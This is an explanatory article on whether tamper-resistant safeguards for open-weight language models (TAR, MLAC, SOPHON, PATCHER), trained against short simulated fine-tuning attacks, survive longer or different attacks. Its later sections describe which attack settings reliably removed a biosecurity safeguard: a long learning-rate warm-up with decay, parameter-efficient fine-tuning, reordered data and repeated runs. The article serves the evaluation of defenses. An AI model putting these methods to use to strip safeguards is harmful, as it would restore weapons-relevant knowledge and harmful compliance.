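# Does tamper resistance learned from short simulated attacks hold against longer and different ones?

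## What is being extrapolated, and how is the length of an attack measured?

An open-weight language model is one that anyone can download, run and change. Its weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text. Before release, developers often build a safeguard into the weights, which is a property they want to persist, such as refusing harmful requests or lacking knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access to the model can also filter inputs and outputs, and can withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. It can do neither for copies of the weights it has published, so the safeguard has to persist no matter who has a copy.

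A fine-tuning attack is further training of a released model to remove its safeguard. The attacker uses ordinary fine-tuning, as honest users do to adapt a model to their own work. Each training step computes the model's error (the loss) on a batch of examples and finds the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight so that the loss falls. The optimizer then turns the gradient into a small change to the weights, scaled by a setting called the learning rate. Common safeguards fail quickly under this training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which ten harmful requests with compliant answers were enough to make a model produce harmful responses.

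Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives such attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) proposed training for it directly, with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The paper assumes an attacker with unrestricted access to the weights but limited compute. Such an attacker might fine-tune for 500 steps, but will not use a significant fraction of the compute that pre-training took, since anyone with that much could train an unprotected model instead. The range between those two amounts of compute is enormous, and TAR's simulated attacks last 64 steps. Whether resistance extrapolates from them to real attacks depends on what counts as a longer attack and what counts as a different one.

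### The two loops

TAR starts from a model that already has some safeguard, which need not resist tampering, and then runs two nested loops. In the inner loop, the defender simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, then measures how well the safeguard has held, using examples that were not part of the attack. In the outer loop, the defender returns to the weights from before the attack, updates them based on that measurement, and repeats the process. Tamirisa and colleagues made 750 outer-loop updates for hazardous knowledge and 100 for refusal. The scheme comes from meta-learning, which usually looks for a starting point from which a few steps of fine-tuning lead to a good solution, whereas TAR looks for one from which a few steps fail to give the attacker what they want.

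The defender minimizes the following quantity over the original weights $\theta$:

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta); \mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

$\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model's weights at the end of a simulated attack, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over attacks drawn from a fixed set, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the safeguard still works after the attack, as measured on the held-out examples $\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}$. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ keeps the model useful. It is calculated with the unattacked weights on harmless text, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$, and adds the ordinary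 language-modelling error to a penalty for changes in the model's internal activations since before this training began. The two factors $\lambda$ weight the two losses. Tamirisa and colleagues weighted tamper resistance against retention 4 to 1 for biosecurity and cybersecurity, 3 to 1 for chemical security, and 0.1 to 1 for refusal.

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ measures different things for different safeguards. For refusal it is a preference loss, which is low when the attacked model still ranks a refusal above the harmful answer. For hazardous knowledge it is negative entropy, which is lowest when the attacked model gives every possible next word equal probability. An earlier approach tried to raise the attacker's own training loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried a version of it, the loss spiked in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then stayed low, so the defense failed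 even within the 64 steps. With entropy, the attacker's loss stayed high throughout the simulated attack. A stretch in which the training loss stays high and barely falls is called a loss plateau, and much of the later argument concerns how long it lasts.

Two shortcuts make the scheme computationally feasible. First, TAR uses a first-order meta-gradient, which takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack shifted the weights by a fixed amount. This avoids tracing how a small change in the original weights alters each of the 64 steps that follow, as an exact update would require. Second, the defender scores the safeguard at several points along a single simulated path, for example at every fourth step, so that one 64-step path also provides several shorter attacks.

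### More steps, another procedure, other data

The training horizon, $T_{\text{train}}$, is the number of steps in a simulated attack, and the attack horizon, $T_{\text{test}}$, is the number of steps in a real or evaluation attack after release. The notation comes from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, which presents PATCHER, a defense with a longer training horizon than TAR's. The defender checks the safeguard at $z_{T_{\text{train}}}(\theta)$ but needs it to hold at $z_{T_{\text{test}}}(\theta)$, where $z_t(\theta)$ denotes the weights after $t$ steps of attack. Tamirisa and colleagues write $K$ for the training horizon. In their algorithm, $K$ is also the number of attacks sampled per update, because a path of $K$ steps can supply $K$ attacks of increasing length.

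An attack can fall outside $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ by running for more steps. An attack of the same length can also fall outside it if the attacker uses different data or changes the training procedure. The attacker might change the optimizer, the learning rate, the batch size, or the choice between updating all weights and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters instead. Researchers call differences between the simulated attacks and later ones a distribution shift, and in practice attacks combine several kinds of shift.

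TAR's biosecurity evaluation mostly changes the length of an attack together with something else. The six attacks in the training set all run for 64 steps at batch size 64 with the AdamW optimizer, and all update every weight. They differ only in their training texts and in their learning rate, which is either $2 \times 10^{-5}$ or $4 \times 10^{-5}$. The evaluation set has 26 attacks, all of 500 steps. Two of them differ from a simulated attack only in length. Eighteen also change the procedure: six use another optimizer, six another learning rate or learning-rate schedule, four another batch size, and two parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The remaining six change the data, but only two of these train on restricted text from a source that the defender never used. Tamirisa and colleagues could not find an unseen dataset of equal quality for chemical security or cybersecurity, so the evaluation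 in those domains includes no attack that uses restricted text from a new source.

This composition limits what we can learn from an average over the 26. If an attack with parameter-efficient fine-tuning succeeds at 500 steps while the two length-only attacks fail, then the change of method mattered. But we don't know whether that change would have been enough on its own, because the list contains no 64-step attack with an unfamiliar method.

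### Steps, examples and distance

The literature mostly measures the length of an attack in steps, which are a poor unit for comparing attacks because batch sizes differ. A simulated TAR attack runs for 64 steps at batch size 64, so it processes 4,096 examples. A 500-step evaluation attack at the same batch size processes 32,000. The standard test attack on PATCHER runs for 2,000 steps, but at batch size 4 it processes only 8,000 examples.

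The attack's 8,000 examples consist of 1,000 distinct ones, each used about eight times. Of these, 200 are harmful and 800 are mathematics problems, so the attack processes about 1,600 harmful examples, fewer than half as many as a single 64-step TAR simulation on restricted text. Repetition also varies within TAR's evaluation. The main set of restricted biology text has 7,558 samples, so a 500-step attack goes through it roughly four times, while a simulated attack does not complete a single pass. The unseen biology dataset has almost 600,000 samples, so 500 steps cover about a twentieth of it without repeating any.

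Distance is a third unit: how far the attack carries the weights from where they started. For a large family of optimizers one can estimate it from the settings alone. AdamW is a variant of Adam, and Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, showed that Adam changes a weight at step $t$ by approximately

$$\Delta_t = \alpha \cdot \hat{m}_t / \sqrt{\hat{v}_t}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\hat{m}_t$ a running average of that weight's gradient and $\hat{v}_t$ a running average of the gradient's square. The scale of the gradient cancels, and in common cases the ratio lies between −1 and 1. Each weight therefore moves by roughly at most the learning rate per step, and by at most the number of steps times the learning rate over a whole attack. For TAR's simulated attacks at the higher learning rate this gives $64 \times 4 \times 10^{-5}$, or about 0.0026, and for a 500-step attack at the same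 rate about 0.02.

This estimate is a rough ceiling, and the true movement is usually smaller because gradients from different batches partly conflict and successive moves cancel. The movement can also exceed the estimate. If a weight's gradient has been zero at every earlier step, Kingma and Ba's bound allows a single move of about 3.2 times the learning rate at their default settings. The estimate also ignores AdamW's slight shrinking of the weights at each step. Plain gradient descent has no comparable ceiling, because the size of each move depends on the size of the gradient, and two of TAR's evaluation attacks use an optimizer of that type.

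The table compares the three units. The example counts and distances come from multiplying the published settings, assuming an Adam-type optimizer and a constant learning rate.

| Attack | Steps | Batch size | Examples processed | Learning rate | Ceiling on movement per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, simulated | 64 | 64 | 4,096 | up to 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0026 |
| TAR, evaluation, hazardous knowledge | 500 | 64 | 32,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 |
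| The same at the lowest learning rate | 500 | 64 | 32,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 |
| TAR, evaluation, refusal | about 170 | 32 | 5,410 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0017 to 0.0068 |
| PATCHER, simulated | 300 | 4 | 1,200 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.003 |
| PATCHER, evaluation | 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 |

The attacks rank differently depending on the column. PATCHER's 2,000-step attack has four times as many steps as TAR's 500-step attack but a quarter as many examples, and the maximum possible distance is the same for both. At the lowest learning rate, a 500-step attack on TAR cannot move a weight as far as the 64-step simulation could, so a safeguard that survives it has been tested against more steps but hardly against more distance. The refusal attacks are the mildest extrapolation. Tamirisa and colleagues specify them as ten passes over 541 conversations, which at batch size 32 is about 170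 steps and only a third more examples than a simulated attack. These quantities can also differ between versions of the same method. The version of TAR trained for comparison in the PATCHER study kept the 64 steps but cut the batch size of the simulated attacks to 4, so each one processed 256 examples instead of the original 4,096.

No single unit suits every purpose. The number of examples, or preferably the number of words, tracks how much computation the attacker uses, which is what TAR's threat model limits. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting floating-point operations in the neighbouring field of jailbreaks, attacks that work through the wording of a request and leave the model's weights unchanged. It argues that success rates at a fixed number of queries hide the attacker's real effort, because some attacks can take orders of magnitude more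 computation than others. Distance is closer to what the defender has to extrapolate, because the defender has checked the safeguard only in the region that the simulated attacks reached. But distance leaves out direction, and an attack with unfamiliar data may leave that region after a short move.

### What counts as a broken safeguard

For hazardous knowledge, the standard outcome is forget accuracy, the share of multiple-choice questions about the restricted subject that the model answers correctly. The questions usually come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues built with specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Their paper, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), describes 4,157 questions, but Tamirisa and colleagues count 3,668 in the version they used. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%, and the defender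 wants a score close to that. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it rates most probable.

Li and colleagues based the questions on precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, because publishing questions about the knowledge itself would be hazardous. To check this approach, they set aside 122 biosecurity questions that were too sensitive to release, and found that two models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after the knowledge was removed. A model with a low score probably lacks what a malicious user would need, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan.

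The forget accuracy that counts as full recovery also differs by subject. The unprotected model in TAR's experiments, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scores 70.5% on biosecurity, 47.8% on chemical security and 46.4% on cybersecurity. A rise from 25% to 45% after an attack would therefore be less than half of a full recovery in biosecurity but nearly a full recovery in the other two subjects.

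For refusal, the outcome is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. ASR has no natural chance level, and each response must be judged. In the PATCHER study, the main judge is a second language model that scores each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as success. The ASR depends heavily on the choice of judge. For a model with ordinary safety training, after the same kind of attack and on the same set of requests, the main judge gave an ASR of 56.0%, while four alternative judges gave between 19.5% and 31.1%. Counting scores of 4 as successes raised the main judge's figure to 65.5%. Comparisons between defenses under one judge can still be informative, but comparing ASRs from papers that use different judges and requests is much less so.

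Either measure can mislead unless one also measures general capability. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could obtain strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would be useless. Such a model would score about 25% on WMDP and fulfil no harmful requests. They therefore also report two scores from before the attack. One is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, leaving out those related to the restricted subject. The other is the score on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades multi-turn conversations. General capability did fall in the biosecurity experiments, where raising $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 1 to 4 lowered MMLU accuracy from 62.5% to 54.7%.

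An average score can hide damage in particular subjects. Li and colleagues' removal method barely lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU average, but it greatly reduced accuracy on introductory virology and computer security, which are closely related to the restricted subjects.

Capability after the attack also matters. If forget accuracy stays low because fine-tuning damaged the model's general abilities, that attack has failed, but a gentler one might succeed. Where TAR kept forget accuracy low, general accuracy after the attack was also low. Tamirisa and colleagues regard this as the attacker's problem, but concede that it could also affect honest users whose data happen to contain restricted material. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026), a shared framework for testing tampering attacks, reports safety and capability scores side by side and searches over attack settings separately for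 each pair of model and attack, so that one badly chosen learning rate is not mistaken for resistance.

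## How far past the simulated attack did the first results reach?

The two earliest attempts to train models against short simulated attacks came before TAR, and both were tested on attacks much longer than the simulated ones. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) used a very small text classifier and *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used image models, so neither tested a large language model.

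Both papers explain the idea with the same picture, which suggests why a short simulation might be enough. Fine-tuning moves the weights downhill on a loss landscape, and it can get stuck in a local optimum, a hollow where every small step leads up. The defender tries to leave the released weights in a hollow for the harmful task while keeping the model good at its intended tasks. If the hollow is deep enough, it hardly matters whether the attacker takes 50 steps or 5,000, so the simulation only has to be long enough to show that the model is stuck.

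### A small text classifier

Henderson and colleagues trained BERT-tiny, a small language model, to identify people's professions from short professional biographies and to be hard to adapt to identifying their gender. They replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their" because otherwise even a model with random weights could learn the gender task to over 90% accuracy from ten examples, and a safeguard could have done little to prevent this.

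Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has the same two loops as TAR. The outer loop changes the original weights to raise the gender loss, averaged over all the simulated steps, while keeping the profession loss low. During training, MLAC also tunes the simulated attacker's learning rate and starting output layer to make the attack as effective as possible.

The test attacker was strong for such a small experiment. It could train for up to 1,000 steps, more than 60 times the 16 steps simulated during the defender's training, and it had 50 trials to search for the best learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of layers to freeze. Henderson and colleagues even let it pick its settings by their scores on the evaluation data, which a real attacker could not do. Even so, when it attacked the model trained with 16 simulated steps, it reached only about the same accuracy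 on the gender task as a model with random weights. With zero simulated steps, the defender only scrubs information from the model as released, and this did nothing to stop fine-tuning, so the simulation was necessary.

That ratio overstates how far the resistance extrapolated. Henderson and colleagues distinguish between making an attacker need more data and making them need more compute, and they studied only the first. Their attacker had a small sample of labelled biographies. After many passes through a small sample, a model learns little from further steps, whether or not it has a safeguard. The experiment shows that pre-training no longer helped an attacker with little data, but not how long the safeguard would last against one with plenty of data and time. The paper also leaves larger models, related datasets and parameter-efficient fine-tuning to future work.

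### Image models and a late recovery

SOPHON simulates attacks of 50 steps, which Deng and colleagues describe as enough to approximate the point where fine-tuning converges. They varied the simulated learning rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$ and the batch size between 50 and 250, but always used the Adam optimizer. In the main experiment, they took a classifier trained on ten classes of photographs and tried to prevent its use on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of animals and vehicles in ten classes, where guessing gives 10% accuracy.

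The standard test attack ran for 5,000 steps, 100 times as many as in the simulated attack, and made 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images. An unprotected model reached about 85% accuracy, and a model trained from scratch reached about 63%. The protected model reached at most 15% with any of the three fine-tuning methods tested. With a batch size of 50, the same 20 passes took 20,000 steps, and the protected model still scored 9.9%.

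These attacks used Momentum, an optimizer based on plain gradient descent. Deng and colleagues got very different results with Adam, the optimizer in their simulated attacks. Accuracy was still 10.0% after ten passes, or 2,500 steps, but averaged 23.2% after 15 passes and 50.2% after 20. Over 30 more passes, it levelled off at 75.6%, below the 89.9% that Adam reached on the unprotected model but well above the 63.5% from training from scratch. An attack with Adadelta, which also adapts its step sizes, ended at 78.8%. Attacks with Adagrad, a third optimizer of this kind, averaged 49.8%, but the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 points over five runs.

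The Adam attack differed from the simulated attacks almost only in length. The defender had simulated this optimizer, including with the default learning rate and batch size, and the attacker's images came from the same dataset as the defender's. The model's accuracy stayed at chance for 2,500 steps, 50 times the simulated length, and then recovered. Flat accuracy during an attack is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the attack continued.

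It is less clear why Momentum failed where Adam succeeded. Adam cancels the scale of the gradient, so it keeps moving the weights even where gradients are tiny, whereas Momentum would almost stop. This would explain the difference, but Deng and colleagues didn't test it. If this is right, the 20,000-step result is less impressive than it looks, because the attack may have taken many steps without moving the weights far.

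Deng and colleagues also protected an image generator, trying to prevent its use on photographs of faces. Here the attacker's error was still falling when the test ended. It was 0.750 after 15 passes and 0.705 after 20, compared with 0.479 for a generator trained from scratch. They did not compare simulated attacks of different lengths for either kind of model, so we can't tell from SOPHON whether 100 simulated steps would have delayed the recovery.

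In both early papers, the test of a safeguard is whether an attacker would do better to start from scratch. By this standard, the Adam attack partly succeeded. It gave a better classifier than training from scratch, but took 40 to 50 passes instead of three or four. The standard makes sense for small models, because retraining them takes little compute and few attackers would bother with an attack that takes much more. A safeguard that meets this standard gives a large language model much less protection, because pre-training takes so much compute that an attacker could run a far longer attack than any in these papers and still save almost all of it.

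### Hazardous knowledge after 500 steps

Neither method transferred easily to large language models. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted both to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they used for TAR. Their version of MLAC for biosecurity lowered general accuracy on MMLU from 67.3% to 49.1%, and accuracy on the biosecurity knowledge it was meant to block still averaged 50.6% after attack. Their version of SOPHON left the model no longer useful, with an MMLU score of 27.2%, barely better than guessing.

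TAR did much better. The evaluation attacks ran for 500 steps, about eight times the 64-step training horizon. The table gives averages over all the attacks in each subject (26 in biosecurity and 24 in each of the others), with each attack run three times. For comparison, it includes RMU, a removal method that does not simulate attacks and that Li and colleagues published with the WMDP questions.

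| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy, no safeguard | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Forget accuracy, TAR before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| Forget accuracy, TAR after attack | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Forget accuracy, RMU after attack | 64.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| General accuracy, no safeguard | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General accuracy, TAR before attack | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

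In biosecurity, attacks on TAR recovered an average of about 17% of the accuracy the safeguard had removed, while attacks on RMU recovered about 86%. In cybersecurity, attacks on TAR recovered about 22%, slightly more than in biosecurity despite a lower final score, because there was less accuracy to recover. In chemical security, they recovered nothing.

The attacks behind the biosecurity average had very unequal results. Tamirisa and colleagues report that nearly all of them left forget accuracy close to chance, so a few must have recovered much more than the average suggests. They identify parameter-efficient fine-tuning and some unfamiliar learning rates as weak points.

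The simulated attacks are clearly responsible for most of the resistance. TAR's initial safeguard for hazardous knowledge trains the model to turn restricted text into random internal activations. On its own, this safeguard lowered biosecurity accuracy to 27.3%, but the test attacks raised it back to 61.6%. When Tamirisa and colleagues left out the safeguard and used only simulated attacks, the model scored 47.3% as released and 35.5% after the test attacks. Oddly, fine-tuning this model on restricted text mostly made it worse at the restricted subject. This is consistent with how the outer loop trains the model, since its tamper-resistance loss is computed only on the attacked model and not on the model as released.

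The result does not extend to refusal, even though the attacks on refusal were much shorter. Most ran for about 170 steps, less than three times the training horizon, but the model trained with TAR still fulfilled 63.9% of harmful requests afterwards, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Before any attack, the TAR model fulfilled more harmful requests than the other model, 31.4% compared with 14.7%. The refusal attacks also used a dataset that the defender had not simulated, so we can't say how much of the failure was due to length. But the safeguard that held at eight times the training horizon was one that restricted hazardous knowledge, and we shouldn't assume that another kind would hold as far past its training horizon.

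### What the resistance cost

General accuracy on MMLU fell by 12.6 points in biosecurity, 11.7 in chemical security and 7.5 in cybersecurity, an average of 10.6. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the biosecurity model lost about 30% of its accuracy above chance. The four defenses in the main comparison that didn't use simulated attacks each lost at most 2.3 points, but all of them failed under most attacks.

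The initial safeguard alone lowered general accuracy in the biosecurity experiment by 7.6 points, so simulating attacks was not the only cause of the drop. Raising the weight on the tamper-resistance loss from 1 to 4 also lowered general accuracy, by 7.8 points, and reduced average forget accuracy after attack from 39.9% to 35.2%. A developer could reasonably prefer the lower weight, which keeps most of the resistance and much more of the model's usefulness.

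For refusal, the score for multi-turn conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

The models could still learn harmless material. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics texts, its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while forget accuracy rose by only two points. This is encouraging for honest users, but the test was gentle. The fine-tuning made two passes through the data, at a tenth of the lowest learning rate used in the simulated attacks for hazardous knowledge.

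### A single attack of 1,000 steps

Tamirisa and colleagues claim in the conference version of their paper that the safeguards withstand "hundreds of steps of fine-tuning", and they support this mainly with accuracy results at 500 steps. The longer version also includes plots of attacks that run for 1,000 steps.

One plot compares the attacker's training loss on TAR and on a model protected by LLMU during a biosecurity attack at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. LLMU removes knowledge by raising the loss on restricted text. The loss on the LLMU model fell in under 20 steps to the range where forget accuracy recovers. On the TAR model, it never fell below 7 during the 1,000 steps and stopped falling after about step 200.

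The loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or part of a word), averaged over the text. Llama-3-8B-Instruct chooses from 128,256 tokens, so a model that rated them all equally likely would have a loss of

$$\ln(128{,}256) \approx 11.76$$

At a loss of 7, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of $e^{-7}$, or about one in 1,100. That is over a hundred times the probability under a uniform guess, but a model with that loss can't write a coherent sentence about biology.

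The plot also tracks entropy, which TAR's outer loop trains the attacked model to keep high. Entropy also has a maximum of 11.76, reached when all tokens are equally likely, and it stayed close to that for about the first 200 steps. This is direct evidence that the trained property lasts longer than the simulated attack, but three times as long rather than sixteen.

The attacked model's loss on the restricted text stayed high to the end of the run, about 16 times the training horizon, but the near-uniform predictions that the defender had trained for lasted only about 200 steps. After that, the model's predictions presumably became more confident without becoming more accurate. The continued high loss still defeats the attacker, but it is a side effect of the training, and there is less reason to expect a side effect to last than a property that the defender optimized directly.

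The attack also went less far beyond those in the main evaluation than its step count suggests. It ran for twice as many steps, but at half the highest learning rate used there, so the upper limit on how far it could move a weight was no higher.

The plot shows one run. When Tamirisa and colleagues later repeated 1,000-step attacks with the data in new orders, the plateau was consistent for only 500 steps.

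### Simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps

Another plot bears more directly on extrapolation because it varies the length of the simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues trained biosecurity safeguards with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each one for 1,000 steps with restricted text from a dataset held out of training. In each case, the attacker's loss plateaued and then dropped. Longer simulated attacks led to a higher plateau and a later drop.

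This is the paper's best evidence that longer simulation produces longer resistance, and it is hard to reconcile with the simple picture of a hollow. The plateau grew gradually as the training horizon increased. If a short simulation either trapped the model or failed to, we would expect the plateau to appear at some horizon and then last indefinitely. Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that a defender can gain robustness by using more compute, and they chose 64 steps as a compromise between the two. They also cite the MLAC experiment, which points the same way but measured how well an attacker with little data ended up, not how long the safeguard delayed an attacker with more.

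A longer simulated attack also gives TAR more points at which to score the safeguard. With one score every four steps, a 64-step path has 16 scored points and an 8-step path has two. The longer simulations also train on more restricted text and move the weights further from their starting point. Any of these differences could have lengthened the plateau, and an experiment that held the number of scored points fixed would help separate them. The distinction may not matter to a developer who only wants to know whether longer simulation works, but it matters to someone who wants the same benefit with less compute.

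The reported forget accuracies come from attacks of 500 steps, and the evidence beyond that is mainly plots of the attacker's training loss. Loss and accuracy are usually linked, as they were for LLMU, but a high loss doesn't guarantee a low score on multiple-choice questions. The model only has to rate the correct letter above the other three, however unlikely all four are, so some knowledge could return while the loss on whole texts is still high. Ruling this out would require measuring forget accuracy throughout the 1,000 steps.

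Finally, four training horizons are too few to say how resistance grows beyond them. If the length of the plateau is proportional to the training horizon, simulating 640 steps instead of 64 would make it ten times as long, and a defender with enough compute could plausibly hold out for 5,000 steps. If each doubling of the training horizon instead adds the same number of steps to the plateau, going from 64 to 640 would add only about as many steps as going from 8 to 64 did, because each increase is about three doublings. Tamirisa and colleagues report only that the plateau lengthened at every training horizon tested, which fits both patterns, but the two give very different predictions for an attack of several thousand steps.

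## Did the results hold when the attacks were repeated independently?

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked the models that TAR's developers had released, largely using the developers' own code and attacks from their evaluation. The researchers were not hostile to the idea of tamper resistance. One of them, Peter Henderson, was first author of the earlier experiment with a small text classifier, and they discussed their setup with Tamirisa and colleagues. At 1,000 steps, every type of attack they tried could remove most of the safeguard, although some succeeded only in some runs.

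Qi and colleagues tested only biosecurity, the one subject with a public checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). They left out refusal because TAR's reported benefit there was marginal. Tamirisa and colleagues had trained the first version of the checkpoint, TAR-Bio-v1, partly on contaminated data and later replaced it with TAR-Bio-v2. At their request, Qi and colleagues reported results mainly for the second version. Before any attack, that version scores close to chance on the biosecurity questions, while the unprotected model scores about 70%.

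All the attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, almost 16 times the training horizon, with the AdamW optimizer and a learning rate that the defender had simulated. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training texts.

| Change from a simulated attack, besides length and data order | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Result over five new runs |
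|---|---|---|
| None | about 45% | best run above 60% |
| Half the batch size | near chance | best run above 60% |
| Short warm-up of the learning rate | near chance | best run above 60% |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | safeguard largely broken | safeguard largely broken |
| Longer warm-up, then a decaying learning rate | not tested | most accuracy recovered, consistently |
| The same schedule, on text the defender had classed as harmless | not tested | most accuracy recovered |

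### The same attacks with the data in a new order

The first three attacks in the table come from the original evaluation, where two had failed completely and one had partly succeeded. Qi and colleagues changed only the order of the texts. The originally reported accuracies fell within the range of the new results, so the original measurements were correct, but each came from a single run, and results varied widely between runs. For each attack, the best of five runs recovered at least three quarters of the accuracy that the safeguard had removed.

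The attack in the first row is the best test of whether resistance extends to longer attacks, because it uses the same texts, optimizer, learning rate and batch size as one of the simulated attacks and differs only in length and data order. In the original evaluation it was the most successful of the three, which is odd because the other two are less like the simulated attacks. Variation between runs explains this more easily than any property of the safeguard.

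Data order can matter because each batch changes the weights slightly, and the next gradient depends on the new weights. Two attacks that start with different passages therefore take different paths. A simulated attack also covers only about two thirds of the 6,046 restricted biology passages available to it, so a defender who simulates a few paths has not necessarily blocked the others.

One might object that the best of five runs exaggerates an attack's strength. For a safeguard on public weights it is the relevant figure, because the attacker can repeat an attack, test each result and keep the best one. If a single run succeeds with probability $p$, and runs are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ runs is

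$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

An attack that works only one time in five has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. The attacker needs five runs on average, so the safeguard multiplies the compute required by five. Qi and colleagues estimate that a single 1,000-step attack on restricted text takes between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $9 \times 10^{17}$ floating-point operations. Five times that is still little compute for the attackers TAR is meant to stop, whose only limit is a compute budget well below that of pre-training.

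Averaging over runs can hide a successful attack. Suppose one run reaches 60% and two others stay at 28%. The average is about 39%, which suggests that the safeguard mostly held, even though the first run gave the attacker a model with most of the restricted knowledge restored.

### The fault in the data sampler

The original evaluation missed this variation because of a software fault, described by Tamirisa and colleagues and also by Qi and colleagues. TAR's code was written to shuffle the texts using a seed that the user could set, but a Hugging Face component that divides the data among processors replaced that seed with a default one. Qi and colleagues add that the component could also switch off the shuffling. They avoided both problems by shuffling the texts before the component received them.

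The fault affected TAR's training as well as its testing. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the data orders in their test attacks were a subset of those in the simulated attacks. So when a test attack used the same texts and batch size as a simulated one, it probably began with the same batches in the same order, which the defender had unintentionally trained against. The later steps were new, but the attack reached them from a region of weights that the outer loop had already adjusted. The early results therefore tested whether the defense held for more steps along a familiar path, which real attackers have no reason to follow.

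After correcting the fault, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack on a biosecurity model five times, each with a different data order. In all five runs the attacker's loss stayed on a plateau for about 500 steps, and then the runs diverged widely. In this experiment, then, resistance lasted about eight times the training horizon without depending on a lucky data order.

An attack that fails in all five independent runs could still have a true success rate as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level, since $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. The full biosecurity evaluation is somewhat reassuring, because Tamirisa and colleagues report a consistent plateau for nearly all the attacks in its 78 runs of 500 steps. But those runs use many different settings, so they don't give a precise success rate for any one attack.

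The repeats also weaken some of the evidence from longer attacks. The run in which the attacker's loss never fell below 7 in 1,000 steps is one of several possible outcomes. The comparison of simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps has no reported repeats. Its overall pattern, in which the loss dropped later when the simulated attacks were longer, may well be real. But the exact step at which each plateau ended could partly reflect the data order, especially for plateaus that lasted beyond 500 steps.

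### The same length with changed settings

The attacks became unpredictable when the data was reordered, but certain changes to the training procedure made them reliable. Qi and colleagues first replaced the developers' custom training code with Hugging Face's standard trainer, keeping the attack settings the same, and the attacks generally became more stable and more successful. Two programs can implement the same nominal settings differently, and an attacker would probably choose Hugging Face's trainer because it is widely used.

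Qi and colleagues then changed the learning-rate schedule of one of the original attacks, whose results had varied widely between runs. The original schedule had a short warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually so that the first steps are small, followed by a constant learning rate. They lengthened the warm-up and made the learning rate decay afterwards. The attack then recovered most of the restricted accuracy consistently, with no noticeable increase in compute. Because they made both changes together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

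Qi and colleagues chose this schedule after looking at how TAR worked. In the original attacks, the loss spiked during the first few steps and the gradients were extremely large. They suspected that the first updates damaged the model and that the attacker then struggled to repair it. With the new schedule, most of the spike disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. Under AdamW, an extremely large gradient does not by itself cause an extremely large update. But the first step does move almost every weight by the full learning rate, and a warm-up shrinks the early steps. Whatever the mechanism, the result limits what we can infer from a plateau, because its length depends on both the safeguard and the attack. The same model can show a long plateau under one learning-rate schedule and little or none under another.

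This also leaves the evidence for 500 steps incomplete. The final TAR evaluation includes attacks with a short warm-up and attacks whose learning rate repeatedly decays and restarts. It does not include the schedule that Qi and colleagues found most reliable, and they report accuracy after 1,000 steps rather than 500. Their smoothly falling loss suggests that the safeguard would fail earlier under that schedule, but finding out when would require measuring forget accuracy during the attack.

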